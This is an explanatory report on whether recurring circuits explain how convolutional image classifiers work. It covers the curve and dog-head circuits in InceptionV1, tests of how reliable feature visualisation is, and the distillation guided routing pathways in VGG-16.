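# Do recurring circuits across layers explain how convolutional networks process images?

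## What a circuit and a pathway are in a convolutional network

A convolutional network is a type of artificial neural network that takes in an image and produces numbers, most often one score for each category of object it can recognise. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the network's rules by gradually adjusting millions of numerical weights until the scores match the labels on a large collection of photographs. The finished network can classify new photographs well, but its makers cannot explain how. One proposed explanation is that the network relies on circuits, which are small groups of feature detectors in successive layers, connected by weights and reused for many different images. Other researchers think that many of the reported circuits and pathways are artifacts of the search method, or that the descriptions divide the network into the wrong parts.

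Convolutional networks dominated computer vision from roughly 2012 to 2020, according to *Image Classification with CNNs*, a lecture for Stanford's computer vision course (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025). Since 2021, transformers, which came from language processing, have taken their place.

### From pixels to class scores

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Li and colleagues use the example of a 32-by-32-pixel picture and a filter with 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 weights. The network places the filter over a 5-by-5 patch of the picture, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, and adds up the 75 products and a constant, the bias, to get one number. Repeating this at every position where the filter fits gives a 28-by-28 grid (32 − 5 + 1 = 28). Each filter produces one such grid, called a channel, so six filters produce six channels. Many papers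 call a channel a neuron or a unit.

The next layer takes those six channels as input, so its filters have a depth of six. Each channel in the second layer has its own 5-by-5 grid of weights for each channel in the first. These grids are the connections that circuit researchers study. A positive weight means that activity at that position in the earlier channel raises activity in the later one, and a negative weight means that it lowers it.

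The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is an operation between the layers that replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, a filter might have 3 by 3 weights, with each row reading −1, 0, 1, and a bias of −1. Over a patch that is dark on the left and bright on the right, with rows of 0, 0, 1, the products add up to 3 and the bias lowers the sum to 2, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Over the mirror image, with rows of 1, 0, 0, the result is −4, which ReLU turns into 0. A uniformly bright patch gives −1, which also becomes 0. The channel responds to one particular kind of edge and outputs 0 otherwise. Without ReLU, a stack of convolutions would amount to one large linear operation, and extra layers could do nothing that a single layer could not.

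A channel in the first layer depends on a tiny patch of the image, and channels in later layers depend on larger ones. The size of that patch is called the receptive field. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) points out that two layers of 3-by-3 filters cover 5 by 5 pixels and three cover 7 by 7. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives a general rule that also accounts for the stride, the number of positions a filter moves at each step. The total starts at 1, and each layer adds its filter width minus one, multiplied by the strides of all the layers before it. The rule also covers pooling, which keeps the largest or the average value in each small window. For example, a 3-by-3 convolution, followed by 2-by-2 pooling with a stride of 2 and another 3-by-3 convolution, has a receptive field 1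 + 2 + 1 + 4 = 8 pixels across.

Receptive fields grow through the network, so later channels can respond to larger patterns. Li and colleagues show first-layer filters that pick out oriented edges and opposing colours, and deeper filters that respond to structures such as eyes and letters. One or more final layers combine the last channels into a score for each class, and the softmax function converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1.

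### The images and the networks

Most of the evidence comes from networks trained on ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly competition around it, which began in 2010. Simonyan and Zisserman used a version with 1,000 classes and 1.3 million images for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. Top-1 error is the proportion of images for which the highest-scoring class is wrong. Top-5 error is the proportion for which the true class is not among the five highest-scoring classes.

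*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) presented AlexNet, a network with five convolutional layers and 60 million parameters. Its top-5 error of 18.9% was far below the previous best.

VGG-16, one of Simonyan and Zisserman's networks, has 13 convolutional layers in sequence, all with 3-by-3 filters. Three fully connected layers follow, in which every unit is connected to every unit in the previous layer. The number of channels per convolutional layer rises from 64 to 512, and the 13 layers have 4,224 channels in total.

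*Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. Each of the network's nine modules passes its input through parallel branches, with 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters and a pooling step, then stacks the resulting channels. The second module, for instance, combines 128, 192, 96 and 64 channels into an output of 480.

ResNet, described in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), adds skip connections. A block of layers computes a function F of its input x, and the network adds the input back channel by channel, so the output is F(x) + x. Adding skip connections to a 34-layer network cut top-1 error from 28.54% to 25.03%, and He and colleagues went on to train networks of 152 layers. Skip connections make it harder to describe a network as a series of successive layers. In VGG-16 a signal can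 reach the fifth layer only through the fourth, but in ResNet a channel's value can bypass a whole block, and a later layer receives the sum of that value and what the block computed.

### Circuit, pathway and activation pattern

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that opened a long study of InceptionV1, defines a circuit as a set of features and the weighted connections between them in the trained network. A feature may be a single channel or a weighted combination of channels in one layer. The strength of a connection between two combinations is found by multiplying the layer's weights by both combinations. The essay's examples include a circuit for curves that spans two layers and one for dog heads that spans four. Training fixes the weights, so a circuit in this sense does not change from image to image. A researcher can examine its weights without showing the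 network any images, but needs images to work out what the features respond to. Several branches of InceptionV1 pass through an intermediate 1-by-1 convolution. For these, Olah and colleagues simplify the circuit by multiplying the two sets of weights into one, which, as they note, ignores the ReLU in between.

*Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) defines a pathway as a sub-network that connects the input to the output, and represents it as a list with a 1 for each unit inside and a 0 for each unit outside. Some methods select a pathway for a single photograph by ranking the units on some measure of their importance for that photograph and applying a cut-off. Others pool many photographs to select a pathway for a whole class. A different photograph, measure or cut-off can give a different pathway in the same network.

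An activation pattern has a 1 for every unit whose activation is above zero on a given image and a 0 for every other unit, regardless of how important each unit is.

The same activation pattern on a hundred photographs of dogs does not establish that the network has a dog circuit. Dogs often stand on grass, so a grass channel in one layer and a dog-face channel in the next may be active together on most of the photographs even if the weight between them is zero. An active unit may also contribute almost nothing to the next layer. For example, an activation of 5 multiplied by a weight of 0.01 adds 0.05 to the next sum, while an activation of 0.5 multiplied by a weight of 3 adds 1.5. The pattern also doesn't show inhibition. In the dog-head circuit, channels for left-facing and right-facing heads suppress each other. On a photograph of a left-facing dog, the right-facing channel may be at zero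 because of that suppression, which looks the same in the pattern as a car-wheel channel that is at zero because the photograph contains no wheels.

Khakzar and colleagues explain that a ReLU network computes a linear function of its input as long as its activation pattern stays fixed. The pattern determines which units take part in that function, but the function also depends on the weights, so two networks with the same pattern could compute quite different things.

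Papers have used the term "circuit" more loosely since 2020, which makes them hard to compare. *EXP-CAM* (2025), on explanations for image classifiers, describes circuits as sparse subnetworks that implement particular algorithms, and traces how automated searches for them spread from language models to vision models in 2024. For comparison, *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), on models that handle both images and text, defines a circuit as a minimal subset of connected components that does the computation for "a specific task or prompt". A circuit for one prompt is close to what Khakzar and colleagues would call a pathway.

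### Four separate claims

The statement that recurring circuits explain how these networks process images bundles together four claims:

1. Existence: the trained network contains groups of features whose connecting weights carry out an identifiable computation.
2. Recurrence: the network uses the same groups for many different images.
3. Succession: the groups run through successive layers, with each stage built from the one before.
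4. Explanation: the groups account for the output, so that someone who knew them could predict the class scores and say how an edit to the weights would change them.

Each can be true while others are false. The curve circuit might work exactly as described but have little effect on whether the network scores "tabby cat" above "tiger cat". A selection method might return the same channels for every photograph merely because those channels are active on nearly everything, which would look like recurrence without showing that they compute anything together. Each image could have an accurate explanation that shares little with the explanation for the next. A circuit's weights are present whatever the image, so recurrence has to refer to the circuit's part in producing the output.

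*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) applied an automated circuit search to five sizes of the Pythia language model, using a sequence-copying task with inputs from four frequency bands. The search found structurally different circuits for different bands, but the connections shared by at least three bands recovered 99% or more of the full circuit's accuracy in all but the smallest model. At least for these models and this task, then, a difference between two discovered circuits is weak evidence that their mechanisms differ.

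### The basic measures

The table gives the measures that recur in this research. The figures about cars are invented.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Replacing a unit's activation with zero, an average or its value on another image, to see what changes | Setting a wheel channel to zero lowers the "car" score from 9 to 6 |
| Contribution score | An estimate of how much a unit's activation adds to the output, usually from gradients | The wheel channel scores 2.8, without any ablation |
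| Share kept | The fraction of units or connections left in the circuit or pathway | 422 of VGG-16's 4,224 convolutional channels is 10% |
| IoU (intersection over union) | The shared members of two sets, divided by all members of either | Two pathways of 100 channels with 50 in common: 50/150 = 0.33 |
| Sufficiency | The circuit alone reproduces the behaviour | With everything else ablated, the network still labels 95 of 100 cars correctly |
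| Necessity | Removing the circuit destroys the behaviour | With only the circuit ablated, it labels 4 of 100 cars correctly |
| Specificity | The circuit matters for its own behaviour and much less for others | The same ablation hardly affects accuracy on dogs |

Contribution scores approximate the effect of ablating a unit, because ablating thousands of units one at a time for every image is slow. One of the scores that Khakzar and colleagues use multiplies a unit's activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when the activation changes slightly. This score can be wrong. Suppose the output is ReLU(a − 1) and the unit's activation a is 2. The output is then 1, and ablating the unit to zero reduces it to 0, a true change of 1. The gradient at a = 2 is also 1, so the score is 2, twice the true change. Their other score, a version of integrated gradients, uses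 the average gradient between zero and the actual activation. Here that average is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is correct. This method takes more computation, since they used 50 steps and the simpler score needs only one run. Both methods give a score of zero to a dead unit, meaning one whose activation is zero for the given image, whereas pruning methods, which remove units while holding the output steady, can select such units.

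This report uses "share kept" instead of "sparsity" because papers define sparsity in opposite ways. When Khakzar and colleagues write of 90% sparsity, they mean that the top 10% of units remain. The share kept also affects how to interpret an IoU. Two random selections would have an IoU of about 0.33 if each kept half the units, and about 0.05 if each kept a tenth, so an IoU of 0.3 is well above chance only in the second case.

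A circuit can be sufficient for detecting cars without being necessary, as when a network has two circuits that can each do it. Specificity has to be tested as well, because the first convolutional layer is necessary for recognising cars but equally necessary for recognising everything else.

### The main positions

Olah and colleagues claim that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, that weights connect them into circuits people can study rigorously, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They call these claims speculative, and Distill, the online journal that published the project, labels the project's articles as early-stage exploratory research. Other researchers start from the images and report that photographs of one class activate strongly overlapping pathways. Khakzar and colleagues object to finding pathways by pruning because it can select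 units unrelated to the image, and they defend selecting units by contribution score instead. Others question whether single channels are the right parts to use, since a network may spread one feature over many channels (superposition). Olah and colleagues also raised this difficulty.

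## The case that circuits can be read from the weights

Olah and colleagues rest their case for circuits mainly on the trained weights of one network, InceptionV1. They make three claims, about features, circuits and universality, and model them on the three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought it worth stating a strong position even though part of it might also be wrong.

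Chris Olah and his colleagues write in "Zoom In" that, after thousands of hours studying channels, they believe the typical one has a simple explanation, though not always one that a person would have guessed. They were puzzled at first by a family of channels that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, but now think these channels help to detect the edges of objects, especially against an out-of-focus background. They offer only anecdotal evidence for universality, the claim that the same features and circuits recur in other networks. Their other two claims, about features and circuits, could be true even if universality is false, but researchers might then have to start afresh with each network.

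*Visualizing Weights* (2021), a later article in the same Distill series, compares a trained network to a compiled computer program, with the weights as the machine instructions. In the conference slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) describes decoding them in two steps, first finding out what every channel responds to and then interpreting the weights between channels. The order matters because a weight of 0.4 from one channel to another means little to someone who does not know what either channel responds to.

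### How the curve circuit works

The best-studied example is a group of ten channels in a layer called mixed3b, or 3b for short. Each responds most strongly to a curve at one orientation and less and less as the curve rotates away from it. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, trace curve-related channels through several layers:

1. The second convolutional layer contains detectors for edges at various angles.
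2. The third contains small curve detectors, including some that respond to several concentric curves at once.
3. Layer 3a contains early curve detectors. Each also responds weakly to a curve turned by 180 degrees, which Cammarata and colleagues call an echo.
4. Layer 3b contains the ten full curve detectors, which have no echoes.
5. Layer 4a uses the result to build detectors for spirals, object boundaries and three-dimensional shapes.

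The step from 3a to 3b is the clearest example of reading a circuit. A 5-by-5 grid of weights connects each early detector to each full detector. Olah and colleagues found that when the two have the same orientation, the weights are strongly positive along the curve and zero or slightly negative around it. When the two have opposing orientations, the weights along the curve are negative.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this layout detects curves. Suppose that five of the 25 weights lie along an arch and equal 0.4, the other 20 are zero, and the later channel has a bias of −1. An arch in the image makes the early detector output 1 at all five positions, so the later channel outputs 5 × 0.4 − 1 = 1. If only part of the arch is present and the detector is active at two of those positions, the result is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, which ReLU turns into 0. Five responses elsewhere in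 the grid also give 0. Suppose also that the early detector for the opposing orientation has weights of −0.4 at the same five positions. If it is active at two of them while the first detector is active at all five, the output falls from 1 to 0.2. The later channel therefore responds strongly only when there are many short pieces of curve in the right places and little evidence of a curve bending the other way.

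The pattern also holds in finer detail. When an early detector is slightly misaligned with the full one, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve that it matches better. The grids of weights also rotate with the orientation of the full detector, a property Olah and colleagues call equivariance. Convolution builds in symmetry under shifts but not under rotation. It is hard to attribute the same arrangement at many orientations to chance, or to a researcher seeing shapes in noise.

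### Seven arguments for a curve detector

Anyone who sees a curve in a grid of weights already believes that the channels those weights connect respond to curves. Olah and colleagues offer seven arguments for that belief and regard them as a general toolkit for testing any feature. They describe the last three as based on circuits.

| Argument | What the researchers do | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
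| Feature visualisation | Adjust an image until it activates the channel as strongly as possible, and get a curve | Causal: they change the image to raise the activation |
| Dataset examples | Collect the photographs that activate the channel most, and find curves | Correlational: the photographs contain other things too |
| Synthetic examples | Draw curves and vary one property at a time | Causal |
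| Joint tuning | Rotate a photograph, and see one detector fade as the next becomes active | Causal, though the background rotates too |
| Feature implementation | Read the incoming weights | Weights |
| Feature use | Read the outgoing weights to circle and spiral detectors | Weights |
| Hand-written circuit | Set the weights by hand and compare the responses | Weights, tested by behaviour |

"Causal" here refers to the link between the image and the channel. None of the seven arguments tests whether the curve channels affect the final class scores. Olah and colleagues also accept that the arguments don't rule out a rare second kind of image that activates a curve detector.

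The drawn curves give the cleanest results because the researchers control everything in the picture. Cammarata and colleagues varied orientation and curvature and recorded how the channels responded. The best drawings produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. Changes in brightness and colour made little difference. They also tested angles to check whether the channels responded to any shape with roughly the right direction. An angle activated a channel when one of its arms lined up with part of the preferred curve, and the response grew as they rounded the corner into an arc. This fits a curve detector that is slightly less selective than its name suggests, because it also responds partially to edges and corners.

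In the same experiment, barely visible changes in orientation or curvature moved the activation by several standard deviations, and Cammarata and colleagues call the detectors fragile. The ten channels also cover orientations unevenly, leaving two large gaps that "double curve" channels, which respond to two orientations, help to fill. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) later used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Gorton found additional curve detectors in those gaps, so the family is apparently larger than inspecting single channels had suggested.

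### The hand-written replacement

The boldest of the seven arguments rests on an attempt to build curve detectors without training. Olah and colleagues call it a clean-room reimplementation, an engineering term for rebuilding something from an understanding of how it works instead of copying it. According to Olah, a small Python program set the weights of hundreds of channels across five layers.

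The program follows the sequence the researchers had read from InceptionV1. It combines edge detectors into lines, lines into early curves, and lines and early curves into full curve detectors. At each stage it places positive weights along the shape it is building and repeats the arrangement at other orientations. The circuit has around 50,000 weights, but because of this repetition a person needs far fewer ideas to write it down.

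*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the artificial channels with the natural ones by testing both on synthetic curves. It reports that the artificial channels "approximate" the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. Olah and colleagues had earlier written that the hand-set weights "significantly mimic" the originals. Neither phrase quantifies the similarity, and a correlation or an error rate would make the claim much easier to judge. The artificial channels are also less robust than the natural ones to changes in colour and texture.

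The experiment supports the claim that the mechanism the researchers described is enough to detect drawn curves. If their description had been wrong, the program built from it would probably not have worked. This does not prove that InceptionV1 detects curves in the same way, because two different programs can give the same answers, but the resemblance between the hand-set weights and the trained ones makes a different mechanism unlikely. A match on drawn curves also does not show whether the replacement could do the original's job inside the full network, where later layers receive curves from cluttered photographs.

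### Dog heads

Curves are simple shapes detected early in the network, and many people who accept that a network detects edges would also accept that it detects curves. People are much more doubtful about detectors for things such as ears and faces. Olah and colleagues therefore describe a second circuit, which spans four layers and ends in channels that respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces.

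ImageNet contains about a hundred breeds of dog, so a network trained on it benefits from having many channels for dogs. In such a network, Olah and colleagues found two mirrored sets of channels spanning three layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Each set inhibits the other, which sharpens the contrast between them. In the final step, a channel has positive weights from both sets, so it responds to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this arrangement "unioning over cases". Because of the mutual inhibition, it behaves a little like XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

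The positions of the weights are also informative. Some channels respond to a head joined to a neck, and their weights for a head are positive only on the correct side. In the final step, the positive weights for the two orientations extend from the centre in different directions, so that the snouts can meet at the same point. This layout is evidence that the detector does not simply respond to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. That would have been hard to establish from photographs of dogs, since almost every dog in a photograph has its parts in the right places.

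Olah and colleagues argue that circuits are falsifiable because a person who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when someone edits it. Olah reports that one such edit, removing the channel for right-facing heads and necks, causes the network to misclassify animals that face right. This is the most direct evidence linking the circuit to the network's output. It supports the account of two mirrored sets only if the network still classifies left-facing animals correctly. Otherwise, the channel might be important for animals in general.

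Olah and colleagues point out that the account is incomplete in one respect. Parts of the head also influence the final detectors through more direct connections that bypass the left and right sets. A diagram of the main connections cannot show how much each route contributes to the result.

### Why the choice of images matters less

An activation pattern depends on the photographs chosen. Grass and dog-face channels may be active together in one collection of photographs and not in another, but the weight between them is the same in both cases. The sign of that weight also shows any inhibition between the channels, which the activation pattern would not show.

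Because the curve circuit is read from the weights, it is better evidence of a mechanism than a list of channels active on pictures of wheels would be. Researchers cannot produce the 5-by-5 arrangement of weights by choosing convenient photographs. They did choose which grids to examine and print, which is a separate problem.

Images still matter for two reasons. First, weights do not show how often the network uses a connection. A weight of 3 from a channel with an activation of 1 on one image in a thousand and 0 on the rest adds 0.003 on average, while a weight of 0.1 from a channel that is always at 1 adds 0.1. The stronger connection may decide the answer for the rare image and be irrelevant to the rest, so a diagram of large weights is a poor guide to what the network does on most images. Second, researchers use images to work out what each channel responds to, and they use those labels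 to interpret the whole circuit.

### What the diagrams leave out

Cammarata and colleagues chose curve detectors partly because they are easy to study. Curves are simple to draw, and the channels are close enough to the input to trace every connection back to the pixels. These are sensible reasons to start with curve detectors, but they also make them unrepresentative. InceptionV1 has roughly 10,000 channels, and in 2020 Olah estimated that his group understood about 3,000 of them quite well, with coverage of about 80% in the early layers. Some of the rest are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe a case where the network has a clean car detector in one layer, then spreads the car feature across channels in the next layer that mostly detect dogs. Even the curve family took Cammarata and colleagues months to study, though they first expected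 to need a week.

*Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022), an outside paper that presents an automated way of extracting circuits, calls the Distill work a promising template and credits it with giving "strong visual intuition" for how simple features combine into complex ones. Such intuition is a good source of hypotheses, but it does not establish how much of a channel's behaviour those combinations account for.

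Layer 3a passes 256 channels to 3b, so a channel in 3b with a 5-by-5 filter has 25 × 256 = 6,400 weights once the intermediate step is multiplied out. Olah and colleagues describe the early curve and line detectors as the main inputs and acknowledge a long tail of smaller connections, many of which they do not understand. Many small weights can together contribute as much as a few large ones. Five hundred weights of 0.01, each multiplied by an activation of 1, contribute 5 if they are all positive, the same as ten weights of 0.5. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and contribute about 0.2. The actual total depends on how the channels behave together on real images.

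The hand-written circuit leaves out the tail and still responds to drawn curves, so the tail is not necessary for that task. But the circuit performs worse on colour and texture, and some of the omitted weights probably help with both.

A narrower problem is that the multiplied-out weights skip the ReLU after the intermediate 1-by-1 convolution. If two channels in 3a, p and q, feed an intermediate channel with weights of 1 and −1, and that channel feeds a curve detector with a weight of 2, the multiplied-out weights are 2 for p and −2 for q. When p is 1 and q is 3, these weights give a contribution of 2 − 6 = −4. In the network, the intermediate sum is 1 − 3 = −2, ReLU turns it into 0, and the contribution is 0. Through this intermediate channel, q can cancel the support from p but cannot make the contribution to the curve detector negative.

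So a diagram can exaggerate inhibition, which is an important part of the explanation of the curve circuit. But Cammarata and colleagues also report a check that does not depend on the shortcut. They ran the whole network on real images and measured channel 379 of layer 3b before its own ReLU. The images that pushed it furthest below zero contained curves more than 45 degrees away from its preferred orientation. The inhibition is therefore real for this channel, even if the grids do not give its exact size. Olah and colleagues do not report a comparable check for the dog-head circuit.

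### How far feature visualisation can be trusted

The most serious doubts are about the labels given to channels. Circuit researchers often use feature visualisations as "variable names", in Olah's phrase, because a picture is easier to remember than a number such as 4b:409. To make one, a program starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the channel's activation, usually with constraints that stop the result from looking like static. If the picture is misleading, researchers will also misinterpret every weight connected to that channel.

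A synthetic visualisation is supposed to isolate what makes a channel activate, which photographs cannot do. In Olah's slides, the photographs that activate channel 4b:409 most strongly contain dogs' heads, but a detector for snouts, or for the fur found on heads, would select much the same photographs. The visualisation shows a snout, eyes and fur arranged like a head, and Olah takes this as confirmation that the channel responds to the whole head.

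Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues in Tübingen tested whether people gain that kind of understanding. In the main experiment of *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), they showed ten people reference images for a channel of InceptionV1 and asked which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. With synthetic images, participants were right 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With ordinary photographs that activate the channel strongly, which the researchers had included as a simple baseline, participants were right 92% of the time and answered more quickly.

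That result shows that feature visualisations carry information about channels in the middle of the network. Borowski and colleagues also found no significant difference between channels picked for being easy to interpret and channels picked at random, which makes it less likely that published pictures show only a few unusually clear cases. But they made the task as easy as they could by taking the two photographs from opposite extremes of the channel's range. Photographs also did better in the comparison than visualisations, which were meant to improve on them.

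Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, then tested the claim about causes more directly. They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. One patch reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. Someone who knows that a channel responds to dogs' heads should be able to predict that covering the head will reduce the activation more than covering the tail.

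The 323 people recruited online for the experiment chose correctly in 67% of trials with feature visualisations and 60% with no reference images. With other kinds of reference image, including photographs and a mixture of photographs and visualisations, they scored 66% to 67%. Always choosing the copy that left the main object uncovered would have scored about 63%. The two lead researchers, who understood the test fully, did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the online participants. Scores varied widely between channels, so some labels are probably much more reliable than others. The patches all had the same size and shape, which limited how precisely they could cover the part of the image that mattered. Even so, a seven-point advantage over having no reference images is small for a method that many researchers treat as showing what causes a channel to respond.

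In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested whether feature visualisations could be entirely wrong. They added a six-unit circuit to InceptionV1 that includes a small classifier for telling photographs from synthetic images. When the input is a photograph, the circuit passes on the response of one unit, such as a feather unit, and when it is a visualisation in progress, the circuit passes on the response of another, such as a donut unit. The resulting unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a donut. Doing this to the whole final layer reduced top-1 accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a ResNet-50, they used a different method to give all 512 channels in a layer nearly identical visualisations, with no change in accuracy.

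Geirhos and colleagues present this circuit as a proof of concept, and nobody suspects that InceptionV1 contains one like it by accident. Reading the weights would help here, because a researcher who traced the connections into the altered unit would find the donut unit, the feather unit and the classifier, and would have good reason to distrust the picture.

Their test of the unaltered network, InceptionV1, matters more. They made visualisations for its output units, whose labels are known because each unit stands for one class. At each layer, they compared the activations from a visualisation with those from photographs of the same class. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The visualisations scored close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers. In those layers, the activations from a synthetic cat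 were about as different from a real cat's as those from a photograph of a pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what anyone can infer from extreme images alone. Someone who knows the images that give a channel its highest and lowest activations, and the two values, can guess the midpoint for every other image and never be wrong by more than half the range. Without further knowledge of the function, no method of using the two images can guarantee a smaller maximum error. For example, two channels might both reach 10 on the same picture of a curve and 0 on the same blank square, while a photograph of a clock gives 9 in one and 1 in the other. The result covers neural networks in general and piecewise linear functions, which ReLU networks compute.

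This worst-case result applies to visualisations used alone, but the case for curve detectors combines them with other evidence. Drawn curves fill in the range between the extremes, and the weights supply the further knowledge that the theorem assumes is missing. The layer-by-layer test covered output units, not channels such as those in 3b. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore rather than to confirm, and always combining it with other methods. They note that Olah's group had also recommended combining methods.

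In 2020, before any of these studies had tested it, Cammarata and colleagues raised the central worry that a "superstimulus", an image made to activate a channel as much as possible, might not represent the channel's ordinary behaviour. They checked this using ordinary images. Channel 379's activation was above zero in 11% of cases. Without seeing the activations, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and images with no curve. The strongest activations came reliably from curves.

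Strong activations are very rare, however, and weak ones come from a mixture of images, so the researchers weighted each level of activation by how often it occurs. An activation of 500 on one image in a thousand then counts as much as an activation of 5 on one in ten. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the channel's total activity. The researchers attribute the rest to labelling mistakes and to noisy images that cause the channel to misfire. To support this, they show pictures of what activated the channel in images that Cammarata had not labelled as curves, and many of these pictures reveal faint curves. But they made the pictures by applying feature visualisation to the channels in 3a, so this part of the answer depends on the method in dispute. The 55% figure is independent of that method, although it relies on one person's labels.

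The label for channel 379 therefore depends little on feature visualisation. Cammarata and colleagues write more generally that a visualisation and a set of dataset examples are together strong evidence of what any channel does, and that researchers can usually understand the main function of a family at a glance. But in the experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, participants who saw both kinds of image did no better than those who saw either kind alone, which counts against that view.

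The dog-head circuit is more vulnerable to this problem than the curve circuit. Olah and colleagues suggest testing the head detectors with images from a three-dimensional model, but they say such tests take much more effort for complex features and recommend reading the weights instead. Reading the weights depends on the labels given to eye, snout and fur detectors in earlier layers, and those labels depend on still earlier ones. An error in any label would lead to a misreading of the later weights, even though they would look just as orderly.

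## The case that similar images follow similar pathways

The second line of evidence starts from photographs instead of weights. Researchers select a pathway for each image and compare the pathways across many images. This avoids most of the doubts about feature visualisation because they don't have to decide what any channel responds to. If the pathways for similar images consistently include the same channels, that supports the claim that circuits recur, but it doesn't show what the channels compute.

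### How distillation guided routing selects a pathway

The method that later studies most often build on or criticise is distillation guided routing, from 2018. Wang, Su and colleagues, in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, attach a gate to every channel of a trained network. A gate is a number that multiplies the channel's output, so 0 switches the channel off and 1 leaves it unchanged. The network's own weights stay fixed. For each image, the procedure runs as follows:

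1. Set every gate to 1 and record the probability that the full network gives to each class.
2. Run the gated network and compute a loss with two parts. The first, the cross-entropy, grows as the gated network's probabilities move away from the full network's. The second, the L1 penalty, is 0.05 times the sum of all the gates.
3. Adjust the gates slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, keeping each between 0 and 10.
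4. Repeat until the gates have had 30 adjustments.
5. Among the settings that gave the same top class as the full network, keep the one with the lowest loss. If there were none, reset every gate to 1.
6. Join the gates from all layers into one vector. For VGG-16, it has about 4,000 numbers.

The loss is −Σ p log q + 0.05 Σ λ, where p is the full network's probability for a class, q is the gated network's probability for that class, and λ stands for the gates. Because the loss doesn't use the true label, the method also gives a pathway for a misclassified image, and that pathway preserves the mistake.

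The penalty pushes all gates towards zero, while the cross-entropy keeps open those that matter to the prediction. Closing a gate from 1 to 0 lowers the penalty by 0.05, so the procedure tends to drop a channel when losing it would raise the cross-entropy by less than that. The number of steps also matters. Wang and colleagues use a learning rate of 0.1 and momentum of 0.9, which carries part of each adjustment over to the next. Under the usual momentum formula, a gate that starts at 1 and has no effect on the prediction would still be at about 0.4 after 20 steps and would reach 0 after 29. A shorter run would have left many more channels in the pathway.

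Wang and colleagues also allow gates to rise above 1, to compensate for activations altered by changes to other gates. The gated network therefore isn't simply the original with parts missing, because some of the surviving channels may be much stronger than they were. Khakzar and colleagues later found a separate problem, which is that pruning objectives can select dead units.

### What the VGG-16 pathways preserve

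Wang and colleagues ran the method on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They compared it with two simpler methods, which repeatedly remove the 2% of weights or channels with the smallest magnitude and stop when the top class changes.

| Method | Share kept | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 100% | 89.99% |
| Removing the smallest weights | 89.23% | 85.42% |
| Removing the least active channels | 88.77% | 84.85% |
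| Distillation guided routing | 13.51% | 88.54% |

Top-1 accuracy was 70.79% in every case because Wang and colleagues accepted only pathways that kept each image's top class. Top-5 accuracy is more informative, since they did not require the other four classes to stay the same. With gates tuned for each image, about 570 of the 4,224 channels were enough to keep top-5 accuracy within 1.5 points of the full network's.

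The comparison gave distillation guided routing an advantage over the simpler methods. It could adjust every gate 30 times and choose the best result, while the simpler methods stopped at the first change in the top class and could not strengthen the remaining channels. The gap shows that tuning gates for each image gives much smaller pathways than ranking by magnitude, but the network may have no sharp boundary between the 13.5% and the rest.

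Wang and colleagues also tested whether each pathway was necessary by switching off parts of it in the original network and leaving everything else alone. When they removed the 1% of pathway channels with the largest gates, top-1 accuracy fell by 33.8 points and top-5 accuracy by 26.9. This 1% is 0.13% of the network's channels, or five or six per image. Removing the whole pathway brought accuracy close to zero.

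The removal test shows that, for many images, the network's answer depends on a handful of channels that the method can find. It doesn't show that these channels are specific to particular images, since the same few might be necessary for every image. Wang and colleagues compare only two orders of removal, from the largest gates down and from the smallest up. Removing a random set of channels of equal size from the same layers would also have been a useful comparison.

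### Grouping images by their gates

To test whether similar images have similar pathways, Wang and colleagues used standard algorithms to cluster the images by their gates in one layer at a time. They then measured how well the clusters matched the ImageNet classes. Homogeneity is 1 if every cluster contains a single class, and completeness is 1 if every class falls into a single cluster. Both scores, and a third that combines them, rose with depth across the 13 convolutional layers.

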